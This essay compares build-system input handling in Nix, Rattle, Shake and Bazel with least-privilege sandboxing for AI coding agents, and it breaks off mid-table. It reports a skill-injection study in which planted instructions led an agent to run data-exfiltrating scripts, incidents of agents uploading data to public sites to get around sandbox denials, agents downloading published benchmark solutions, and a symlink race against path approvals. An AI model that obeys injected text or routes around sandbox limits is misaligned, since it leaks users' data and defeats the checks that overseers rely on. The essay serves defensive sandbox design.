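Nix normally evaluates code written in the Nix language to produce derivations, then builds them. Import from derivation lets the evaluation use the result of a build. According to Nix's *Import From Derivation*, when the code tries to read a file that Nix has not built yet, Nix pauses the evaluation, builds the file and resumes. Nix could handle the archive example by building `release.txt`, reading the names during evaluation and producing a derivation for `release.tar` that declares every file.

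Import from derivation is slow because Nix pauses evaluation to build each file it needs. Nix evaluates code sequentially, so it discovers these files one at a time and can't build them all in parallel. In *An early look at Nix Dynamic Derivations*, Zakaria (2025) wrote a recipe that reads the output of a ten-second build step. Evaluating the recipe took 12.15 seconds, before the main build had begun. Nixpkgs bans the feature for this reason. Its developers instead use separate tools that read a project's list of libraries and generate the Nix recipes ahead of time. Import from derivation remains an ordinary part of Nix, documented in the manual for Nix 2.35 (released in June 2026), and a single setting turns it off.

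Dynamic derivations move the discovery of inputs into the build stage. A step can produce a derivation as its output, and Nix then builds that derivation too. A recipe ordinarily refers to an input by naming an existing derivation and one of its outputs, but with this feature it can also refer to the output of a derivation that another step has yet to write. nix.dev describes the feature as generalising the Nix store from an "Applicative" to a "Monadic" build system, and credits the terms to *Build Systems à la Carte*.

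When Zakaria rewrote the slow example this way, evaluation took 0.28 seconds and the ten-second wait moved to the build. The technique could let a build step read a project's list of libraries and write a derivation for each, so developers would no longer need the separate tools. Numtide's *Experimental Mode* documents an early use in go2nix, which builds Go programs. During the build, go2nix runs a Go command to find which packages import which, then registers one derivation per package.

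In March 2025 Zakaria called dynamic derivations "somewhat brittle". nix.dev still lists them as experimental in Nix 2.35, so they are off unless a user enables them. The Lix developers deprecated them in June 2025 because they depend on another experimental system, content-addressed derivations, which in their view has flaws that only a complete rewrite could fix. Lix (2025) removed dynamic derivations that November.

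With either feature, the sandbox around each step is as strict as before. Each step still starts with a complete list of inputs, but Nix writes some of the lists later. In effect, a developer splits one step with dynamic inputs into two steps with static ones. The first finds the names and the second uses them. This approach suits `release.tar`, because a single file contains all the names. It would be clumsy for Bazel's chain of symbolic links, since each link could require another step and nobody knows the length of the chain.

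### Recursive Nix

Recursive Nix lets a running builder request more inputs. Nix gives the sandbox a connection to its daemon, which the builder can use to evaluate recipes and have them built. The results go into the main store, and the builder can use them straight away.

According to nix.dev, the builder can fetch a package by its store path only if the package is already among its inputs or an earlier recursive call built it. Without this restriction, the step could acquire hidden dependencies, or succeed only on machines whose stores happened to contain the right package. The set of readable files grows during the run, but the builder has to give Nix a recipe for anything new.

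Recursive Nix is also experimental and off by default. Nix's *Release 2.35.0 (2026-06-22)* fixes faults in how it handled several connections at once, so the Nix developers still maintain it, but they don't intend to keep it in this form. In *RFD*, a request for discussion about removing recursive Nix, the Lix maintainer jade (2025) reported broad agreement, including from the Nix team, that dynamic derivations would not become stable until something else had replaced recursive Nix.

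Lix removed recursive Nix in May 2025, partly because every build using it depended on the daemon's old communication protocol, which the developers wanted to be free to change, and partly because the code that sets up the sandbox had to depend heavily on details of the rest of Nix (Lix, 2025). According to the release notes, nobody was known to use the feature in production.

In the discussion that jade had started, a user who was moving an organisation to Lix explained that its automated tests used recursive Nix to pass work to a group of build machines. A maintainer suggested adding the ordinary daemon's connection to the sandbox as an extra path. The user couldn't get this to work, but eventually succeeded by deleting a permission check from the daemon and exempting the derivation from the sandbox altogether. Recursive Nix had provided a narrow way for that step to request more access.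 Without it, the user gave the step far more access than it needed.

### Recording reads instead of declaring them

Other build systems let each step read any file, and they record which files it read. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes one such system, Rattle. A Rattle script is essentially a list of commands in a workable order, with no declared inputs. Rattle traces which files each command reads and writes, and stores hashes of their contents. When the same command comes up again, Rattle skips it if all the hashes still match.

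Rattle users can't forget to declare an input because they don't have to declare any. The Rattle paper's example of a typical makefile names the C source files but omits the compiler and the headers, so Make would not rebuild the program after a change to either. Rattle would record both. Dynamic dependencies also need no special treatment, since Rattle would run `tar` and record whichever files `tar` opened.

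The security drawback of tracing, however, is that it can't block access to a file. Rattle gets a list of the files a command used only after the command has finished, and the list doesn't show the order in which they were used. Spall and colleagues write that they "cannot prevent or otherwise redirect an in-progress access". If a compromised compiler read the user's private key, Rattle would record the key as an input, but by then the compiler could have sent it to someone else.

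Rattle stops with an error in some cases, called hazards. For instance, one command may read a file that a later command overwrites, so running the script again would give the first command a different input. This check finds inconsistent scripts but doesn't protect the file, because the second command has already changed it by the time Rattle reports the error.

The accuracy of a record also depends on the tracing. *Forward Build Systems, Formally* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2022) uses Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that whenever a model of Rattle finishes a build without an error, the result is the same as running the commands in a plain script. The proof assumes that the trace is complete and correct, but Rattle does not check this. Rattle can use several tracing methods of varying precision, and it doesn't track operations on directories. In an ordinary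 build, a missed read may leave a file out of date until somebody rebuilds everything. An attacker would have a reason to look for reads that the tracer misses.

A record of one run can still help someone write the permissions for the next. In *what is a build system, anyway?*, jyn notes that nearly all modern build systems that run separate programs have the compiler list the files it used, and that this list is available only after the first build. Some build tools also trace a step to enforce its declared list of inputs. A developer could trace the word counter once and turn the result into a strict list, which would remain accurate until someone changed which headers the program includes.

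### Requests through a mediator

Excel, Shake, Bazel and recursive Nix handle a newly discovered input in much the same way. The build step passes the input's name to a mediator, which is a part of the build system outside the step. The mediator makes sure the input exists and is up to date, supplies it and records the request. Run-time approval for agents, in which a person or program decides on each new access, has the same basic form.

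A mediator limits what a step can read only if the step has no other way to read it.

| | How a step gets a new input | Can it read a file without a request? |
|---|---|---|
| Shake | Calls `need` with the file's name | Yes, with an ordinary file operation |
| Bazel's engine | Calls `env.getValue` | Yes, but the guide warns against it |
| Recursive Nix | Sends a recipe to the daemon | Only the files already in its sandbox |
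| Rattle | Opens the file | Yes, and Rattle records it afterwards |

According to Bazel's guide, if a function reads a file directly, Bazel won't rerun the function when the file changes. The rule against direct reads depends on well-behaved code and would not stop a malicious function. In the model of Mokhov and colleagues, the type of a task enforces the rule. A task has to work for every suitable *f*, so it can't contain any file operations of its own, and `fetch` is its only source of data. Real programs need a sandbox to enforce the rule. Denying access by default blocks other routes to data, and the mediator then allows access to one input at a time.

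The set *G* of granted accesses can start small and grow with each request. If the program requests only what it needs and the mediator grants every request, then at the end of the run *G* equals *N*, the set of accesses the task needs. The run then has no false denials and no excess authority, even though nobody could have listed *N* at the start.

Build systems can grant requests this freely because few requests need vetting. Suppose someone adds the path of the developer's private key to `docs.txt`. The rule for `release.tar` would request the key along with the documentation. Shake has no rule for making the key, so it would treat the key as a source file and supply it, and `tar` would put it in the public archive. Shake's records would show what had happened, but nothing in the mediated design would prevent it. The rule would be a confused deputy, using the developer's authority to read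 a file that someone else had chosen. The same request would fail in a Nix sandbox because the key would not be there.

The damage in this example is limited because the program is fixed. Whatever someone writes in `docs.txt`, the rule can only read a list of names, request those files and run `tar` on them. It can't search the home directory for other keys or send them to a website. Given the same files, it also makes the same requests in the same order, and build systems rely on this when they check old records to see whether a result is still current. A reviewer can read the rule's few lines and see how it chooses its inputs without knowing what they will be.

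The set of possible inputs can also be known in advance, even when the actual inputs are not. `INDIRECT` may refer to an unexpected cell, but only to a cell, and the spreadsheet's owner decides what the cells contain. A recursive Nix builder can add packages only by supplying recipes for them. The person who sets up such a build can therefore work out the worst case beforehand and make anything private inaccessible to it. Within those limits, a request from a fixed program is good evidence that the task needs the input, so the mediator can grant it without requiring a reason.

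## Why an agent's inputs cannot be listed before it starts

Much like the rule for `release.tar`, an AI agent finds out what to read next by reading something else first. But the agent uses a language model, instead of a few fixed lines of code, to turn the contents of one file into the next request, and a model can respond to what it reads in more ways than anyone could list beforehand.

### The declared set and the needed set

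Suppose a user gives an agent a request *q*. Let *r*ₜ be the agent's read at step *t*, which may be of a file, a web page or the output of a command, and let *o*ₜ be the contents that come back. Then

*r*ₜ = π(*q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where π stands for the model and the software around it. Only the first read depends on the request alone. To work out the fifth, someone needs the contents of the first four.

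Let *R* be the set of reads in *N*, the set of accesses that the task turns out to need. If someone declares a fixed set *A* before the start, the false denials are *R* ∖ *A* (the reads in *R* but not in *A*) and the excess authority is *A* ∖ *R*. For an agent, *R* is complete only when the run ends.

An agent's reads are what *Build Systems à la Carte* calls dynamic dependencies. The paper lists a static task's inputs by running the task with a dummy `fetch` that records each requested input but returns no value. With an agent, this would record only the first tool call, because the model would have no result on which to base the second.

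A cautious designer could instead declare everything that might be read, whatever the inputs contain. For the spreadsheet formula `INDIRECT`, that means every cell. An agent with a command line can write out any path, so the list would have to include every file its user account can open and every host it can reach. A list that is certain to cause no false denials would therefore not restrict the agent at all. Someone who knows the project may still be able to guess most of the files, but only measurement can show how often such guesses are wrong.

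Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. *R* may therefore differ from one run of a task to the next.

Even a complete list of what a task needs may not settle what to grant, because many online services bundle permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for programs that use their services. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can hold either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which one is smaller depends on whether the user worries more about damage or leaks. Xu found no single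 smallest grant for 30–33% of the Microsoft tasks and about 3% of the Google ones. Those tasks came from groupings in the tables, so the shares for real work may differ. A file sandbox has less of this problem because it can grant access to one file at a time.

### A worked example

In the earlier word counter example, with invented numbers, the project folder holds 60 files: 3 source files, 12 test files and 45 others. A system folder holds 900 installed library files, and the rest of the user's home directory holds 20,000 files, including private keys. These counts exclude the compiler and other standard tools, which the agent can use in every case.

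The agent needs to read 9 files for the task. It runs the tests and reads 4 of the test files. The error output points to a function in one source file, and that file refers to a second. The code there splits text into words with an installed library, and a settings file selects the library's mode. The agent reads the settings file and then 2 of the library's files, where it finds that this mode counts an empty last line as a word.

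| Declared before the start | Files in *A* | False denials | Excess authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: source files and tests | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Medium: the project folder | 60 | 2 | 53 |
| Broad: the home directory and installed libraries | 20,960 | 0 | 20,951 |

Under the narrow declaration, the agent can see that the count is one too high but not why. It might subtract one whenever the text ends with an empty line. That fix would pass the tests but give wrong answers as soon as someone changed the mode. Under the medium declaration, the agent can see the setting but not what it does. The broad declaration allows a proper repair but exposes the private keys. The user could not have listed exactly the nine files needed without first finding the bug.

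The table also treats access as lasting for the whole run. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a task in which an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. At first the agent needs only the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. It needs the second file later, for a limited time. A fixed list that includes both files covers what the agent ends up needing, but it grants access to the second file too early and keeps it available for too long.

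### No developer and no fixed program

A phone app's security policy, which states what the app may do, usually comes from its developer and its code. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent has neither source, because no developer had the user's task in mind and the agent in effect composes a new program as it works.

Their example involves GitLab, a site where software teams keep code and discuss bugs. A user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". A least-privilege policy would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and deny it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request. After that, the policy is short and fairly exact, so for some tasks a good list of what the agent needs can be written before the first tool call.

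The user then asks the agent to summarise issue 745, which requires it to read the discussion but no longer to write in the comment box. If the old policy stays in force, the agent keeps its access to the comment box, and an instruction hidden in a stranger's comment could exploit that excess authority. The user could clear the agent's memory and have the system derive a new policy from the second request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, with the drawback that the agent loses what it has learnt. If the agent keeps its memory, the system has to change the policy while untrusted text from the issue is part of the conversation. And if issue 745 depends on another issue, a policy that allows access only to 745 will block information that a good summary needs.

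Requests also leave things out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on requests with missing details. The agents mostly guessed and carried on instead of failing, and in 56–68% of runs they crossed at least one boundary on what they should have done. If a request doesn't say which folder to clean up, nobody can derive an exact list of permissions from its text.

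The argument is weaker for agents with a narrow job. A company that sets up an agent to answer questions about deliveries knows which database the agent needs and can write the list once, much as the developer of a phone app can. Christodorescu and colleagues have in mind a general agent that accepts whatever its user types.

### The labour of writing the list

Evans fixed nine errors to get a working recipe for paperjam, and anyone who builds it afterwards can reuse the finished list of inputs. If declaring the inputs takes *c* minutes and the recipe runs *n* times, the work averages *c*/*n* minutes per run, which is almost nothing for a popular package. An agent's task may run only once, so the user would spend all *c* minutes on that run, and in a bug fix, finding the relevant files can be most of the job. This comparison is an inference from how people use the two kinds of tool. Xu notes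 that there is no public record of the mix of tasks deployed agents receive, so nobody outside the companies that run them can say how often tasks repeat.

However, reuse does not produce tight lists by itself. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a survey of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that software projects run automatically to test or publish their code), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Projects typically run such scripts many times, so writing an exact list would have taken little effort per run. Few people wrote one, probably because surplus permissions cause no errors. Nix authors end up with fairly tight lists without much effort because a Nix build starts with no inputs and they stop adding them once the build works.

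A program could also save labour by writing the list for each task, but so far such lists are not exact. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies gave employees permissions by role because working them out for each task was infeasible. An agent's task arrives as text, so a classifier can read it and predict the permissions. Noyan tested this on 100 office tasks at an invented company, with 15 possible permissions. A small model trained for the purpose withheld a needed permission on 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one on 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, the rates were 11% and 42%. None of the versions tested met the standard Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system, which was to withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding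 Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, found that leading models make both kinds of error with file permissions too.

### Redirection, outside services and other routes

Unlike the rule for `release.tar`, an agent may take up a new goal because of something it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page loading scripts from other sites. Browsers can manage these scripts because the page's owner chooses them, each usually comes from a known address, and the browser limits what they can reach. An instruction to an agent is hard to trace to its source, and nothing confines it separately from the rest of the agent's work.

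In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of redirection by giving a coding agent ordinary tasks along with a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for a certain type of work. Each skill contained an added instruction to run a harmful script, for example one that sent private data to an outside server. The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of 25 runs. It used an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which the researchers picked because such attacks often succeeded on it, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. In the formula above, an attacker who writes one of the *o*'s can influence every later *r*. A request from an agent is therefore weaker evidence of need than one from a build step, and a list based on a recorded run could include reads that only an attacker wanted.

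Agents also act on services outside the machine. If a build fails, Nix can delete its temporary files and start again, but deleting a comment on GitLab does not help if someone has already read it. Outside services change from day to day. Nix handles this with a hash stated in advance, but a user who asks an agent to look something up cannot state the hash of a page the agent has not found yet. These differences are inferences from how the services work, and they matter only for tasks that use outside services.

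When a sandbox refuses a compiler a file, the compiler stops or uses a fallback that its programmers wrote, but an agent can invent its own fallback. Bühler and colleagues describe two cases from September 2026 that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it without permission to a public text-sharing site, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, several agents were building a spreadsheet under an instruction to use only local files. A fault in their environment kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. A sandbox that wrongly denies an agent access can therefore cause a leak, which rarely happens when a compiler can't find a header.

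It is less clear how often agents behave this way. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which web search was switched off in OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, but a second search tool was later found to be still available. The agent had tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs, or 0.18%. Those attempts may not have been evasion, since the tool was on offer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test closer to everyday failures, with 11 models and 544 scenarios. Six of the models chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate a temporary failure and to treat stronger tools as a last resort, which suggests that agents don't usually do this already.

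### Measurements of what agents read and contact

Few studies have recorded which files and hosts agents use, and most cover only programming. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed logs from 557 real coding sessions but looked only at documentation, which accounted for 3.2% of the events. About 60% of those events involved files meant for agents, such as a project's standing instructions in `AGENTS.md` or notes that the agents had written for themselves. A project's owner could easily list such files. The logs did not show web pages that agents read in a browser. One family of agents edited files through shell commands, so Gao and Chen could detect its work on documentation only by searching the text of the commands for file names.

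Bühler and colleagues avoided that problem by recording system calls, which also captures the files and hosts used by any script that the agent starts. They ran Codex on 77 tasks, three times each, with three models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means that the runs used the same commands, files and hosts in the same proportions. Sets of runs that included a different task averaged 0.30. A record of one run therefore helps predict what the next will use, but it would be unreliable as an exact list. In 46 of the 77 tasks, none of the three runs contacted any host except the one that provided the model.

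One task was to find the invented entries in a bibliography. The skill for this task recommended looking up papers in Google Scholar, PubMed and Crossref. In three runs with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent correctly identified the invented entries every time.

| Service | Recommended by the skill | Contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Yes | In all three runs |
| Google Scholar, PubMed | Yes | Never |
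| OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | No | In all three runs |
| DBLP, DuckDuckGo, Bing | No | In one run |

An allowlist copied from the instructions would have included two services that the agent never reached and left out two that it used every time. It is unclear whether the agent needed those two. It gained nothing from DuckDuckGo and Bing, where its searches produced no usable titles, so blocking those searches would not have been a false denial.

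What an agent reads differs from what it needs. Bühler and colleagues found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 task and model combinations in which all three runs passed the tests. *ContextBench* (2026) measures the difference for source code. Experienced developers worked back from known solutions to 1,136 programming tasks and marked the code someone would need to understand to write each solution, an average of about four files per task. Depending on the agent and model, agents read 59–73% of the marked files, and 34–75% of the files they read were marked. The models date from 2025 and solved only about 36–53% of the tasks, so some of the missing reads probably explain failures. Still, a list of permissions copied directly from a log of an agent's reads would omit needed files and include unneeded ones.

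### The case for a coarse list

An inexact list may be good enough. In the invented example, suppose the user had declared the project folder and the installed libraries. That list has 960 files. It causes no false denials but leaves excess authority over 951 files. Almost all of those are code that anyone could download, and the agent still can't read the private keys. The user could also reuse the list for every later task in the project, which spreads the work of writing it over many tasks, much as with a Nix recipe.

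Much programming work seems to fit inside such a boundary. Bühler and colleagues removed the harmful instructions from the skills and repeated their tasks. In 25 runs, they found that the agent never read credentials, changed files outside its workspace, ran untrusted programs or contacted hosts that weren't on a list. The sample was small, covering only five tasks, and their rules allowed the agent to read ordinary files anywhere.

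*ContextBench* compared two different working solutions for each of 82 tasks and found that the code needed for one overlapped with the code needed for the other by 95% on average. The choice of repair therefore matters less than the invented example suggests, at least within a repository (a project's folder of code and its history). Developers marked the needed code only within the repository, so the figures cannot show how often an agent needs a library or a web page.

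The best evidence on removing web access comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), where Liu and Han tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and other requests from public software projects. They dropped eight tasks that need a public web service to check the result. On the rest, the agents could contact only the model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93–95% of 391 tasks, depending on the software around the model, and 80–84% of the 45 hardest. Liu and Han had first allowed web access, but in 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published solution. They discarded those runs, so there is no fair comparison with agents that had web access.

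These tasks suit a closed sandbox unusually well because someone had already prepared an environment for each one, whereas a user's own project may need a new library halfway through. Even so, the experiment ran into an undeclared input. The search tools of one agent, OpenCode, download a program the first time they run, and they failed until Liu and Han installed that program in advance. A list with one repository, one set of programming tools and one package registry would have covered the program only if the registry carried it.

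There is less evidence for other kinds of work. *EverydayBench* (2026) compares two levels of access for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 everyday digital tasks. The agent passed 32% of them when it could only search the web and 32% when it could also operate a browser. Limiting the agent to search did not lower its pass rate, but 25 tasks are too few to reveal a small difference, and in both cases the agent could find information from anywhere on the web.

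Narrowing a list from the whole project to a few files is harder. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested a coding agent with and without an index of the project's code. In 44% of runs without the index, the first five files the agent found included at least one it needed. With the index, the figure was 85%. So a program can often find a good starting point, but that doesn't provide the full set of needed files, and building the index requires reading the entire project first.

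If a list proves too short, the user can widen it and run the task again, as Evans did with paperjam. This works when the first attempt changed nothing outside the sandbox and failed in a way the user noticed. An agent that subtracts one from the word count appears to have succeeded, so its user has no reason to try again. If the sandbox logged every access it refused, the user would see that the agent had tried to open two library files, and could add the library before the second run. That run may take different steps and need something else, so the number of attempts has no fixed limit, whereas a build with static inputs needs no further additions once its list is complete.

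## What the sandboxes around coding agents allow by default

Coding agents mostly come with coarse sandboxes. A typical sandbox lets the agent change files only in one project folder and blocks most network access, but lets it read almost any file on the computer.

The table compares five products. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, Cursor and Zed are code editors with an agent built in, and Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. The defaults come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Sandbox*, OpenAI's *Permissions*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Zed's *Sandboxing*. These pages date from June to November 2026, except the description of Cowork, which is from May.

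| | On by default | Reads | Writes | Network | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Almost the whole computer | Working directory and a temporary directory | Each new host needs approval | Shell commands |
| Codex | Yes | Files in general | Workspace and temporary directories | Off | Commands and built-in file operations |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Almost the whole computer | Workspace and temporary directories | A built-in list of sites, plus the user's own | Shell commands |
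| Zed | Yes, since release 1.14 | Most of the computer | Project folders and a temporary directory | Each host needs approval | The terminal and web-fetching tools |
| Claude Cowork | Yes | One chosen folder and a settings folder | The same, unless mounted read-only | A list of permitted sites | Code that the agent runs |

OpenAI states that Codex can read files in the default mode but doesn't specify which ones. Its example of a stricter profile starts by denying access to the whole disk, which implies that the default mode does not.

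### Open reads

These products follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice for writes and network connections, refusing whatever nobody has permitted. But the four coding tools permit all reads except those someone has listed as forbidden, and that list can be very short. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default leaves credential files readable and that no built-in list protects them. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can always read `~/.ssh` under the default settings. Many developers keep their private keys in that folder.

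In the word counter example, an agent with these defaults could read all nine files it needed, including the installed library that explained the bug. It could also read the other 20,951 files, including the private keys. It could write only to the project folder, where the repair belonged.

One practical reason to allow reads across the disk is that ordinary programs depend on files all over it. In a post announcing its sandbox, Zed gives a Bubblewrap command that mounts the computer's whole file tree read-only and then runs `echo`. Without the mount, the command fails because the sandbox doesn't contain `echo`. Nix can provide a program and its libraries without the rest of the disk because it records what each package in the store refers to. On most developers' machines, several package managers have installed tools, some in the home directory, and no single record covers them all, so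 a vendor can't easily work out which files `npm test` will open.

Open reads are also less dangerous when the network is closed, since a command that reads a private key can't send it anywhere. Anthropic therefore advises users to limit both file access and network access. Data can still leave the machine, however. Anthropic points out that the files Claude reads go to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox. Data can also leak through a site the user has permitted.

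The network defaults vary more than the table shows. Claude Code and Zed start with no permitted domains, while Cursor starts with nearly 100. Most of Cursor's belong to package registries and programming languages, but the list also includes `github.com`, `google.com` and every subdomain of `googleapis.com`.

The options also change quickly. In May 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) described Codex's network access on a Mac as either fully on or fully off. By July, OpenAI had documented permission profiles, still in beta, that let users list individual domains.

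### Mechanisms and coverage

On a Mac, the four coding tools all use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox framework, which Nix uses too. On Linux, Claude Code and Zed use Bubblewrap. Codex uses Bubblewrap with a system-call filter and falls back on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up access to files before it starts another program. Cursor uses Landlock and falls back on Bubblewrap. Bubblewrap can leave a file out of the sandbox, while Landlock leaves the file in place and blocks programs from opening it.

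Windows has no ready-made equivalent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox for it. Zed and Claude Code can sandbox commands on Windows only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

With each of these mechanisms, any program that a sandboxed command starts has the same limits as the command. Rules based on command names are much weaker. Cursor originally relied on a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that permission to run `zsh`, or even an innocent-looking program such as `find`, gave the agent more power than intended. Cursor chose to build a sandbox instead of making the list more detailed. Zed similarly points out that an agent could get around a rule forbidding `git` by starting it from another shell, from a script with a different name or from Python.

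Codex also cleans up environment variables, a little like Nix does. Vaughan reports that Codex rebuilds the home directory setting, the search path and a few other variables before each command, so passwords stored in the user's terminal session don't reach the command.

Most of these products sandbox commands one at a time and leave the agent itself outside. This is a larger difference from Nix, which runs the builder and everything it starts inside the sandbox. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox. So do hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools).

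Adding a file to the sandbox's `denyRead` list stops shell commands such as `cat` from opening it but doesn't stop Claude's Read tool, which can mislead a user who is trying to protect the file. A Read deny rule in the permission settings blocks both, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox. Without the sandbox, the rule would still block the Read tool and recognisable commands like `cat`, but Anthropic notes that a Python script could open the file.

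Users can avoid this problem by putting all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate program that applies Seatbelt or Bubblewrap to everything Claude Code starts. It begins with no network access and only a few writable paths. The user then has to allow access to the project folder, Claude Code's configuration and temporary files, and the model's address. Signing in with a Claude account requires access to two more addresses.

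A user can write this list in advance, like the inputs of a Nix recipe, because Claude Code is a fixed program whose own needs change little from task to task. The runtime does not restrict reads by default in the same way. A missing settings file is easy to overlook because the runtime still starts, using its built-in limits, whereas it does not start if the file is invalid.

### Cowork's single folder

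Claude Cowork comes closest to Nix's treatment of files. According to Anthropic, it runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and file system. The only parts of the user's disk in the virtual machine are a folder the user chooses and a `.claude` settings folder. Credentials stay in the host computer's keychain. The user can make the chosen folder read-only, writable with deletion blocked, or fully writable.

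Anthropic chose a fixed boundary for Cowork rather than depend on users to approve exceptions, because the office workers who use it probably can't judge whether an unusual shell command is safe, as a programmer might.

This arrangement also suits office work, because the virtual machine supplies the tools and the agent rarely needs anything from the disk except the documents the user provides. A programmer's tools are harder to separate from the rest of the computer, because the agent may have to find out why a program fails with the exact compiler and libraries installed there.

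The strict boundary caused some practical problems. Cowork originally ran the agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only its code execution inside, so the agent can help diagnose such failures. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some have to communicate with databases on the user's computer. Customers' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and administrators have to collect logs afterwards.

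Access to a single folder can still give an agent more than its task requires. If someone chooses a folder containing ten years of tax returns so that the agent can summarise one of them, the agent can read them all.

### Settings that narrow reads

In Claude Code, the setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops the file tools from accessing paths outside the working directories. Sandboxed commands also lose access to the home directory and other places that hold users' files, with some listed exceptions. System directories remain readable, so the compiler still works.

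Cursor added a similar option, Workspace, on 1 October 2026. With it on, the agent has to ask before it reads a file outside the workspace, and its searches skip such files. Sandboxed commands can read the workspace, any paths the user has added, and the system libraries and tools that programs commonly need. The only file they can read in the `~/.ssh` folder is the list of known servers.

Codex's permission profiles allow a more explicit version. This shortened form of OpenAI's example permits reads only in the workspace, the temporary directories and a basic set of system paths:

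```toml
default_permissions = "workspace-only"

[permissions.workspace-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

The `extends` line starts from the standard profile, in which the workspace is writable. The `:root` line denies access to the whole disk, and `:minimal` restores access to the folders that common tools need. The workspace stays writable because a rule for a specific path overrides one for a broader path. Users can also deny access to files within the workspace, such as those ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords.

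This denies reads as well as writes by default, but OpenAI, not the user, decides what `:minimal` includes. In the word counter example, the agent could read the library behind the bug if it was in a system folder that `:minimal` covers, but would get a false denial if the user had installed it in the home directory.

*Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by makandra, describes how a software team blocked shell commands from reading the home directory and then reopened parts of it. The exceptions include the configuration and caches of Ruby and JavaScript version managers, a browser-testing tool, Claude Code's own settings and any other projects the agent should be able to reach. The team also lets `git` run outside the sandbox because the agent sometimes needs to combine or reorder commits.

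These exceptions are much broader than the single packages Evans added for paperjam, because makandra reopened whole directories and gave one program all of the user's access.

### At the boundary

When a command tries something the sandbox doesn't allow, it usually fails with an error such as "Operation not permitted". If the command tried to reach a blocked site, Claude Code adds the site's name to the result, so the model has the cause of the failure. Errors in Nix builds are often less specific.

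Some commands fail even though the user has permitted everything they need. Most database drivers, for example, ignore the settings that direct programs to Claude Code's network proxy, so they can't connect even to a host on the allowlist. Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. The way the sandbox works causes these false denials, so a better allowlist would not prevent them.

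An agent that needs more access can often ask for it. In Zed, it can request access to a particular site or folder, unrestricted network access, permission to write almost anywhere, or permission to run one command without the sandbox. It has to give a reason, which the user sees in the prompt. The user can grant the request for a single action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

To keep such requests narrow, an agent needs information about what the sandbox already allows. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user got a prompt for a command that needed `apache.org`, even though the site was on Cursor's default list. A reply explained that the model had requested general network access because it had no information about which sites the sandbox already allowed, and Cursor treated this as a request for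 access beyond the defaults.

Approving a path during a run also creates a security problem that Nix avoids by fixing its inputs beforehand. In Zed's example, a malicious agent that can already write to `/foo` asks to write to `/foo/bar`. The user sees no extra danger and agrees. Before the sandbox starts, a second agent replaces `/foo/bar` with a symbolic link to the user's home directory. The sandbox would then make the home directory writable, and the agent could add an attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login. The time available to make the switch is usually only a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and refuses to run the command.

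### The unsandboxed retry

If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can rerun it outside by setting the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. Cursor's agent can also rerun a command that failed because of the sandbox, after a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is safe) has reviewed it.

Nix's closest equivalent is the attribute `__noChroot`, which exempts one build step from the sandbox.

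| | `__noChroot` in Nix | Unsandboxed retry in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
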